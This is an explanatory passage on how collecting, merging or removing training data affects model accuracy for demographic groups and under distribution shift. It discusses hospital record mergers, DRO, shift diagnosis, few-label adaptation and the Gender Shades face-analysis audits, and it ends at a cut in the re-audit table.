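When D3M scores a training example, it gives more weight to groups with higher losses. If two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.2, the first gets 79% of the weight. An example with an effect of −0.02 on the first group and +0.03 on the second then has a score of about −0.009. D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains the model. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

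On a version of CelebA where the task is to tell young people from old, D3M raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, from 56.7% with standard training. Group DRO reached 74.8% and subsampling 68.5%. Subsampling discarded 30,000 of the 50,000 images to balance the groups, whereas D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. D3M also came within two points of group DRO on hair colour classification and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, D3M scored 87.2% and group DRO 72.5%, but other studies report 87% to 91% for group DRO.

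A variant needs no group labels, so developers can use it when they don't know where their model fails. It looks for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training set and treats them as a group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.9% to 81.0%.

Many of the images with the most harmful scores were mislabelled. They often came from categories such as young people with grey hair, where some of the hair was actually platinum blond. Jain and colleagues removed the five worst categories, which raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Correcting the labels might work better because it would keep the images. Checking a few thousand suspicious labels may also cost less than finding new people to photograph.

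## Hospital records and other data from mixed sources

A hospital that has already used all its own records can often get more examples of a rare group only by adding another hospital's data. Those records may come from different equipment and reflect different ways of recording illness.

### Adding one hospital's patients to another's

Tan and colleagues tested such mergers on eICU, a database of stays in US intensive care units. They took the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 records each and trained models to predict which patients would die. Each hospital's baseline model learned from 1,000 of its own patients, and the researchers tested it on 400 others. They then trained it again with one of three additions:

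- 1,000 patients of all racial groups from another hospital
- only the patients of one racial group from another hospital, up to 1,000
- 1,000 more patients from the same hospital, as a control

They repeated this with logistic regression, with boosted decision trees and with an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in time order.

Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At hospital 458, every outside source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At hospital 420, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for the two smaller groups, even when the added patients came from hospital 420. Adding patients from the same hospital generally helped, though adding patients from another hospital often helped more.

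A developer has to choose a source before seeing such results. Tan and colleagues tested three plausible rules for choosing: pick the source with the highest share of the target group, the most patients from that group, or the patients most similar to the hospital's own. With logistic regression and boosted trees, none of the rules reliably predicted the change in the group's accuracy. With the LSTM, all three worked for Black patients, but for no other group. In Hong and colleagues' face experiments, by contrast, the group with the lowest AUC gained most from its own data.

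The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst source for each hospital. Calibration is a correction the researchers applied to the model's probabilities after training.

| Added source | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
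| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Without calibration, adding data from a typical source made almost no difference for Black patients, and the worst source lowered performance for them about as much as the best one raised it. Comparing only the best and worst sources also exaggerates the differences between sources. If no source had a real effect and the measured changes varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best of eleven sources would still appear to add about 4 points and the worst to subtract about 4. The spread is good evidence that a hospital can't count on a gain, but weaker evidence that some sources are truly 8 points better than others.

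Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from one medical centre in Boston, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as three separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points for White patients but lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients and 1.8 points for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The urgent admissions included just 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, so the changes for these groups may reflect different results for very few people.

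The MIMIC-IV tests of the selection rules are hard to use because the published tables pair each group's share with a different group's change in accuracy. For example, they list the share of Asian patients beside the changes that the main results report for Black patients. Pairing the figures correctly for Black patients gives a correlation of about −0.25 over nine combinations, which is too weak to show an effect in either direction.

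### Mean discrepancy

Having found that demographic shares predicted little, Tan and colleagues looked at death rates. They define a model's mean discrepancy on a group as the difference between the share of patients it predicts will die and the share who do. If the model makes $FP$ false alarms and misses $FN$ deaths among $n$ patients, then

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{|FP - FN|}{n}, \qquad 1 - \text{accuracy} = \frac{FP + FN}{n}$$

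The first quantity can never exceed the second, so a model with a discrepancy of 10% has an accuracy of at most 90%. A low discrepancy guarantees nothing, because false alarms and missed deaths cancel out. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die:

| Model | False alarms | Missed deaths | Discrepancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that nobody dies | 0 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Predicts 10 deaths, 5 correctly | 5 | 5 | 0% | 90% |
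| Predicts 10 deaths, all wrongly | 10 | 10 | 0% | 80% |

In the hospital data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy, and many results lay close to the limit set by the formula. When an added source reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. Tan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that discrepancy is key to whether new data help. But part of the link follows from the definitions. Results lie on the limit whenever all the errors go in one direction, as when a model misses deaths but raises no false alarms. The correlation therefore shows that the errors went mostly in one direction but doesn't establish that the discrepancy caused them.

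One proposed rule is to add the source that most reduces the target group's discrepancy. This requires retraining the model with each source and knowing the outcomes for a sample of the target group. A developer with the retrained models and these outcomes could compare accuracy directly. Comparing death rates before merging the data takes less work, and it may catch the sources most likely to skew the predictions.

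Calibration also addresses the mismatch between predicted and actual rates. The researchers set aside 200 patients and used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the model's original probabilities to corrected ones. They report that combining calibration with data selection gave the highest best-case results and better worst-case results. In their figures, however, the worst case improved only for White patients, from −3.4 to +1.2 points. It fell from −4.1 to −5.9 points for Black patients and from −3.4 to −13.0 for the "Other" group, and the best case for Black patients also fell. This may be because 200 patients include few from any small group, so the curve mostly fits the majority.

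Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right data matters more than calibration. They base this on comparing the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which strongly favors data selection.

### Sample size against distribution shift

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, had earlier described the conflict behind these results. A new source increases the sample size, which reduces error, but it can also make the training data less like the population the model will serve. In their simplest illustration, a hospital has $n_1$ records of its own and adds others until it has $n$. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far each source is from the target population, the merged data are at a distance of

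$$\delta = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

Real measures of distance don't combine so simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source still moves the training data away from the target if the source is far enough from the target. The greater distance raises an upper bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

The same outside records can reduce a model's error at a small hospital and increase it at a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the error from limited data is $3/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients, and that outside records add an error of $s$ multiplied by their share of the data. A hospital with 1,000 patients starts at 9.5%. Adding 1,000 outside patients lowers the first error to 6.7% but adds $s/2$, so the total falls only if $s$ is below about 5.6 percentage points. If a hospital with 10,000 patients adds 10,000 more,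 $s$ must be below about 1.8 points for the total to fall.

Shen and colleagues used the same 12 eICU hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding data from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. To predict such effects, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its average output as a similarity score. The more easily the classifier could distinguish two hospitals, the less useful their data tended to be for training each other's models, with a correlation of −0.30 across all pairs. Differences between hospitals in patients' age, sex and racial make-up showed no significant correlation with how useful the data was.

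The score was useful for choosing partner hospitals. At Hospital 199, the AUC was 0.842 with the hospital's own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, compute the score on encrypted records, so hospitals can compare their patients without revealing the records. Choosing one partner this way raised overall AUC at ten of the 12 hospitals, and choosing two or three raised it at all 12.

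Those gains are in overall performance. For the worst-off racial group, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples. The percentages are consistent with three more correct predictions among 12 patients at hospital 443 and one fewer among four at hospital 199.

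Tan and colleagues used the same similarity score and found no significant relation between it and group accuracy at any hospital. But with about eleven possible sources per hospital, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.6 to be significant. Such a test would usually miss a relation as weak as the one Shen and colleagues found for overall AUC, so similarity may still be weakly related to group accuracy.

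Whether merging data sources helps also depends on where the model will be used. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict income using census data from 4,000 people in South Dakota, then added data from 12,000 people in California. For logistic regression, accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.5 percentage points overall and by 3.5 for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. On a test set drawn from all the available sources, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.4%. Income may relate differently to the same features in the two states, a Y|X shift that more Californian records can't correct. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, lost no accuracy in South Dakota, so the harm also depends on the model.

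### The hospital as a shortcut

Merging data from two sources can create a spurious correlation that neither source had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with four large collections of chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise a disease using one collection, then added a second to the training data, and tested on both. They grouped patients by hospital and by whether they had the disease. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell in 47 of 108 combinations (43%), even though the test included the hospital that supplied the added images. When they kept the total number of training images the same, it fell in 51% of combinations.

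The cause was a difference in how common the diseases were in each collection. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. When these two are merged in full, 68% of the images but 92% of the pneumonia cases come from the first collection. The hospital then predicts the disease, as the background predicts the type of bird in Waterbirds.

Networks can easily use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, because X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them. Given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image, a network correctly identified which of four collections the image came from 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had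 a lower rate of the disease than the original one.

Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates matched. This balancing improved 45 of the 47 mergers that had lowered worst-group accuracy, but only 33 of them did better than using one hospital's data alone. Balancing worsened 26 of the 61 mergers that had not lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because it discarded data.

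Targeted collection carries a particular risk that the source of a record will reveal the diagnosis. This happens if a developer buys records from another hospital only for sick patients in a rare group. Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion data had a similar flaw, since the largest source contained only benign cases. Buying healthy patients' records from the same hospital as well would reduce the risk.

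### Removing a group by degrees

Researchers can also measure the value of a group's data by removing some or all of it from the training set. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They used five tabular and two medical image datasets and repeated each run ten times.

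Their main measure was equal opportunity, the difference between two groups' true positive rates. A true positive rate is the share of real positive cases that the model identifies, such as the share of sick patients it recognises as sick. If $a$ is the advantaged group and $d$ the disadvantaged one, then

$$\text{EO} = \text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_d$$

A value of zero means the model finds positive cases equally often in both. The table gives results for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

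| Task and group removed | Gap with group | Gap without group | Group's TPR with its data | Group's TPR without its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 8 points | 21 points | 53% | 41% |
| High income (unmarried people) | 36 points | 29 points | 29% | 37% |
| Chest disease (women) | 1 point | 6 points | 44% | 39% |
| Skin tumours (dark skin) | 9 points | 11 points | 61% | 58% |
| Employment (non-white people) | 5 points | 5 points | 79% | 78% |
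| No reoffending (African-American defendants) | 17 points | 16 points | 68% | 72% |
| Low-crime communities (non-white) | 33 points | 28 points | 57% | 63% |
| Good credit risk (people up to 25) | 7 points | 6 points | 82% | 85% |

Only the first three gaps changed significantly, and one of those narrowed. Removing 80% of the group did not change any gap significantly from the original. For women in the income data, almost all the harm came from removing the last 20%, so keeping a modest number of women was enough to prevent it.

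This is consistent with findings that more data raise a group's accuracy. Equal opportunity measures a gap between groups, so it can stay the same while both groups improve, and it ignores errors on negative cases. On the skin images, removing patients with dark skin barely changed equal opportunity. But their balanced accuracy, which also counts errors on negative cases, went from one point above that of the other patients to three points below.

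The choice of measure can't explain everything, though, because the group's own true positive rate was also steady in several tasks. The model may have learned the same relations from the other group's data, or the group's error may already have been near its floor. The experiment also started from complete datasets, so it shows little about what another 50 examples would do for a group that has only 50. Some of the tests were too noisy to rule out sizeable effects. In the credit data, for example, the gap had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs.

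Outcome rates again seem to explain the result for unmarried people. Only 6.7% of them had high incomes, compared with 44.5% of married people. Training on their records probably made the model predict low incomes for similar people, and without those records it identified more of the high earners.

Mislabelling people in a disadvantaged group can do more damage than leaving the group out. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points, as much as when they removed every woman. With that amount of mislabelling, leaving the disadvantaged group out altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. Buying records of patients whom doctors have often failed to diagnose could therefore make a model worse for those patients. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using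 scarce, carefully labelled data for testing before training, and warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

### What a small test group can detect

Many of the hospital results are based on very few people. The next table shows the estimated number of Black patients in a random test set of 400 at four of the eICU hospitals. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the model's accuracy on these patients, assuming its true accuracy is 90%.

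| Hospital | Black patients on record | Expected in test set | Effect of one patient on accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 1,352 | 210 | 0.5 points | ±4 points |
| 73 | 622 | 58 | 1.7 points | ±8 points |
| 167 | 154 | 29 | 3.4 points | ±11 points |
| 338 | 41 | 6 | 17 points | Too few to estimate |

Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because most of their predictions agree. Even so, if the models disagreed about six of the 58 patients at hospital 73, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 4 points, the size of the average gain from the best source. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise but doesn't increase the number of patients. The two hospitals where they report large gains for Black patients with the LSTM, 338 and 199, have only 41 and 42 on record.

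True positive rates are even harder to measure, because they are calculated from positive cases alone. If 5% to 10% of patients die, the 58 Black patients at hospital 73 would include about three to six deaths. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show how much an audit's outcome depends on such limits. They grouped patients in synthetic clinical data in 15 ways and counted how often each grouping produced a significant gap in error rates across 16 diseases. The count correlated only loosely with the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.56), but more closely with its size relative to the smallest gap the test could have detected (0.78).

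*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that even a huge difference may be inconclusive when a group has only a handful of people. A test that finds no significant gap in such a group hasn't shown that the model is fair to it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling these cases unresolved and reporting the group's size, its margin of error and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It lists collecting more data and pooling similar groups as possible responses. A hospital with 41 Black patients may need to buy test cases first. These have to resemble its own patients even more closely than training data do, because otherwise the test measures performance on another hospital's population.

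## Deployment in new places, times and populations

A hospital that adds outside records changes its training data while its patients stay the same. But companies often use a model on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. They may train it in one state and sell it in fifty, or keep using it for years while the population changes. The model may then do badly on most of the people it serves, and whether new data help depends on what has changed.

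### Covariate shift and Y|X shift

A hypothetical model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, based only on whether the patient is over 70. The table gives invented counts for the hospital that supplied the training data and for two hospitals that later adopt the model.

| Hospital | Younger patients | Younger patients who return | Older patients | Older patients who return |
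|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Hospital A | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 420 (60%) |
| Hospital B | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Hospital A shows covariate shift. It has many more older patients, but patients of the same age return equally often. Hospital B shows Y|X shift. It has the same mix of ages, but its older patients return a third as often, perhaps because nurses make home visits that aren't in the records.

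Reweighting can make the training data match hospital A. The developer divides each age group's share of hospital A's patients by its share of the training data, which gives weights of 1/3 for younger patients and 7 for older ones. The 90 younger patients who returned then count as 30, and the 60 older ones as 420, matching the counts at hospital A. The calculation uses the ages of hospital A's patients but not their outcomes.

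The drawback, as with rare groups, is that 100 older patients now carry 70% of the weight, so the average loss is about as uncertain as one from 200 equally weighted patients. If the training hospital had admitted no older patients, there would be no records of them to reweight, and someone would have to collect new ones.

At hospital B both weights are 1, so reweighting by age changes nothing. Without outcomes, the hospital's records look just like the training data. The model keeps predicting that older patients will return and is wrong for 80 of every 100 of them. Outcomes for thirty older patients would probably be enough to show the change, since about six would return, compared with the 18 expected under the old relation. Thirty patients chosen at random would include only about three older ones.

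Shifts like hospital B's seem to be common in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined census and traffic data from different places and years. In 87% of the 169 pairs of settings where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, Y|X shift accounted for over half of the drop. They suspect missing features are the reason. Y|X shift is less likely in photographs, because the image usually contains what a person needs to label it.

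Demographic groups within one dataset seem to differ less in this way. On five common fairness datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model of the same kind could. Methods that work for rare groups may therefore fail in new places.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces many such failures to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the outcome. In the paper's artificial example, the outcome rises with a feature in every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. Group DRO made a similar mistake. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments.

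### How much shift to guard against

Group DRO prepares a model for any mixture of known groups. Other forms of DRO need no groups and guard against every distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{P:\; d(P,\,P_S)\,\le\, r} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $P_S$ is the distribution that produced the training data. A common choice for $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.

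The developer has to choose the radius $r$. Most earlier theory offered little help, because its error bounds only got worse as $r$ grew. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss in the new setting, whose distribution is $P_T$:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L \min_{P:\; d(P,\,P_S)\,\le\, r} d(P, P_T) \;+\; C_2(r) \;+\; C_n$$

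The first term is the distance that the chosen radius $r$ leaves uncovered, multiplied by a limit $L$ on how fast the loss can change. The second term is a penalty for caution, which grows with $r$. The third term does not depend on $r$. For standard training, the first term uses the full distance between the two settings, and there is no penalty.

For example, suppose the new setting is at a distance of 3, with $L = 1$ and an invented penalty of $0.4r$. Ignoring the third term, the bound is 3 for standard training. It falls to 2.4 with a radius of 1 and to 1.2 with a radius of 3, which is just large enough to include the new setting. With a radius of 8 it is 3.2, higher than for standard training, because the model gives up performance to guard against shifts that don't happen. These are upper limits on the loss, so they show the trade-off but do not predict the error.

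Developers can't work out the right value of $r$ from the training data. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible when nothing is known about the shift. In their comparison, DRO does better when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the direction is known and the developer badly underestimates the size, a related method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss on the training data and limits how fast the loss can grow with distance from those data. Both methods need information about the new setting, and a sample from it is the most direct source.

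Robust training has also proved unreliable without such information in tests on real data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting diabetes across racial groups and predicting whether students at new schools will get their next answer right. Some robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new settings, but they lost accuracy in the familiar ones. No method consistently beat ordinary baselines such as boosted trees.

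In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 22 methods, how distributionally robust optimization (DRO) ranked changed greatly from one shift to the next. DRO improved notably when they chose its hyperparameters using labelled examples from the new setting. New data can therefore help robust training even if the model never trains on them.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether accuracy in the old setting predicts accuracy in the new one. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81. Liu and colleagues found only a weak relation for most natural shifts, and almost none for traffic accidents between California and Oregon. Gardner and colleagues' figure pools 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one place is probably easy in another, which would produce a correlation by itself. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a developer choosing a model for a particular new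 place.

### Splitting a drop in performance

A developer who can label enough new examples to test a model, but not to train one, can use them to find out what went wrong. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two settings on inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ in the old and new settings, they define a shared distribution $S$ with frequencies proportional to

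$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the old and new settings. The rise in loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs rare in training}}$$

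The first and third parts come from covariate shift, and the second comes from Y|X shift. In the readmission example, the model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients at the training hospital. The shared distribution for hospital A is 72% younger patients and 28% older patients, which gives the following split.

| Hospital | Rise in error | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Inputs rare in training |
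|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 points | 5.4 | 0 | 12.6 |
| B | 4 points | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When inputs have many features, it is impossible to count every kind of input, so the method trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and uses its probabilities to weight both sets towards the shared distribution.

The split shows where the extra errors occur, but not whether new data would remove them. Most of the rise in errors at hospital A comes from older patients, who were rare in the training data. Collecting more records of these patients would not reduce the errors, because the model already makes the best prediction that age alone allows. Reducing them would require adding another feature.

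Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data, using shifts they had mostly built themselves.

| Training data | Main cause of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education, used in Maryland | Changed relation | Record education | 61% | 70% |
| Only people up to 25, used on all ages | Inputs rare in training | Collect people of all ages | 66% | 73% |
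| Mostly people up to 25, used on all ages | Covariate shift with some coverage | Reweight existing data | 69% | 80% |

Reweighting alone brought the largest gain in the third case, so a developer who already has some data from the new setting should try it before collecting more. Each case tests the remedy that its diagnosis suggests. A stronger test would also try the other remedies in each case, to check whether the suggested one works best.

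The method can also explain why an algorithm failed. Cai and colleagues studied a network that learns features on which satellite images from earlier and later years look alike. Compared with standard training, this reduced the loss from covariate shift, but the relation between the features and the label changed more, so the network did no better overall.

### Searching for weak regions

Developers can look for weak spots before they have any data from the new setting. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate how badly a model could do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Nobody has to list the groups. The developer chooses attributes, such as age and race, and then does the following with labelled data held back from training:

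1. Train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes.
2. Rank the examples by predicted loss.
3. Average the loss over the worst share $\alpha$, with a correction for errors in the second model.

At the training hospital, the 10% of patients for whom the model performs worst are the older ones, with an error rate of 40%. The worst 20% also includes an equal number of younger patients, and the error rate for the whole group is 25%. If 25% is the highest acceptable rate, the model is safe for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data.

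The result also applies to covariate shifts of limited severity. Hospital A has the same mix of ages as a subpopulation of 143 training patients, made up of all 100 older patients and 43 younger ones. The worst seventh of the training data therefore has an error rate of 31%, the same as at hospital A.

Examining combinations of attributes can reveal problems that don't appear when each attribute is examined alone. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, more than a breakdown by either one would suggest. But the search takes the relation between input and label from the existing data, so it can't detect a different relation at hospital B. A high loss may also reflect noise that more examples can't reduce.

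To find regions of strong Y|X shift, Liu and colleagues use labelled examples from both settings:

1. Weight both sets of examples towards the shared distribution.
2. Train one model on the old examples and another on the new ones.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how much the two models disagree. Its branches describe the region in terms a person can read.

The researchers applied this to a model that was trained on 20,000 Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 and then used in Puerto Rico. The tree picked out college-educated people who work long hours in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers then added 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data, chosen at random or from this group. Records from the group improved accuracy more than random ones did, across five kinds of model.

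In this direct comparison under Y|X shift, targeted collection did better than random collection of the same size. However, the search needs labelled records from Puerto Rico, and the experiment had 4,000. A developer with that many could train on all of them instead of collecting 250 more. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary and did not test whether the advantage remains with robust training.

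Liu and colleagues guessed that language affects pay in these jobs, so they went back to the census survey and added each person's English proficiency as a feature. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop relative to California shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. A developer therefore has to know why a place differs before deciding what data to record.

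### Adapting with a few labels

Tamkin and colleagues' gains on wildlife-camera images and on reviews by new writers suggest that labeling a few well-chosen examples can help when the data a model encounters differ from its training data. Later experiments test how few labeled examples are enough.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, trained models on 20,000 people from one US state and used them in another. They did this for 2,550 pairs of states on each of three tasks: predicting people's income, whether they had moved house, and whether they had public health insurance. To bring in general knowledge that the census columns leave out, they wrote each record out as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into 4,096 numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on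 32 labelled people from the new state and used another 32 to choose the settings.

They measured the F1 score, averaged over both classes. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. On the insurance task, the 32 training labels raised the score by 1.2 points on average. The gain rose to 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X shift, enough to beat boosted trees by 2.2 points.

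The comparison included five DRO methods. Among pairs where the best method led by more than one point, the adapted network came first in 86% for income, 86% for moving house and 56% for insurance. This comparison doesn't cleanly test new data against robust training, because the DRO methods used the original columns and did not train on labels from the new state, although they used 32 of them to choose settings. A fairer test gave the network 64 labels in both conditions. On two tasks, training on half of the labels was clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings, but for income it was only marginally better.

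Zeng and colleagues took their 32 labels at random. Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Transport Weights*, choose which target examples to label and reweight the old data at the same time. They minimize

$$\sum_{s,t} \pi_{st}\, c(s,t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_s w_s^2$$

Labelled images $s$ represent each unlabelled target image $t$, where $\pi_{st}$ is the share of the weight that $s$ carries for $t$ and $c$ is the distance between them. The first sum is large when the labelled images representing a target are far from it. The second grows when a few labelled images carry most of the total weight $w_s$, as the 100 older patients did in the readmission example. The algorithm repeatedly labels the image that most reduces the total of the two terms.

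Their test used images of 126 kinds of object, with photographs as the target and paintings, clip art or sketches as the source. With 50 labels from a pool of 52,252 photographs, accuracy was 14 to 20 points higher than with standard training on the source images alone. Fifty labels can't cover all 126 kinds of object, so the model still relied heavily on the source images. The table shows accuracy after 100 labels.

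| Source images | Guo and colleagues' method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| Clip art | 66.2% | 64.0% |
| Sketches | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Part of the gain came from reweighting, which gave the method an advantage before it had any target labels. None of the selection methods compared chose examples at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much better any of them is than random labelling. The method also assumes covariate shift. It chooses examples by their features alone, so at hospital B nothing would direct it towards a change among older patients.

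Labelling can also continue after deployment. In *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026), images arrive in batches of 64, and the model updates itself after each batch by making its predictions more confident. Mistakes can build up this way, so the method occasionally obtains a correct label. It selects batches where the model is fairly confident, then picks the image in each whose prediction has changed most compared with a running average of the model.

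Labeling one image in every 320, or one per five batches, cut the error rate from 66.8% to 59.1% on one collection of shifted images and from 58.0% to 53.9% on another. Choosing batches and images carefully contributed less. With one label for every two batches, careful selection improved average results by 0.4 points for one network and 1.1 for another.

Sparse labels barely helped a model that was almost always wrong. On a collection of especially difficult images, the weaker network's error rate was over 99% without labels and still 97.7% with a label in every batch.

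### Access to the new setting

These methods can use new data only if someone can sample the new setting before or during deployment. For covariate shift, unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate weights and show where data is sparse, but Y|X shift also requires outcomes. Liu and colleagues point out that their search for risky regions can't work when the new setting is completely unknown, and that collecting more data there may raise privacy concerns for marginalized groups.

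Outcomes also have to arrive in time. A hospital learns within a month whether a patient has returned, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Huzaifa and colleagues found that labels during deployment helped much less when they arrived late. A developer who can't get outcomes in time can still use robust training, but has to guess the radius.

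## Deployed systems before and after targeted collection

Most of the experiments so far simulate data collection by adding examples the researchers had held back. In commercial face analysis, companies changed products already on sale, partly by collecting new data, and outside researchers measured the errors before and after.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that label the person in a photograph as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing skin tones, because people with lighter skin made up 80% of one and 86% of another. So the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the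 six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the top three grades as darker.

In spring 2017, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but at least 61% of the errors made by each of the three services. No service had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Photo quality could have explained the difference in error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. Among these, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the portraits show lighter-skinned women, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that photo quality doesn't explain most of the difference.

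The vendors did not say what data they had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training sets contained too few faces like those the services got wrong, but they couldn't check.

### The re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added the vendors Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows error rates for both audits.

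| Vendor | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |

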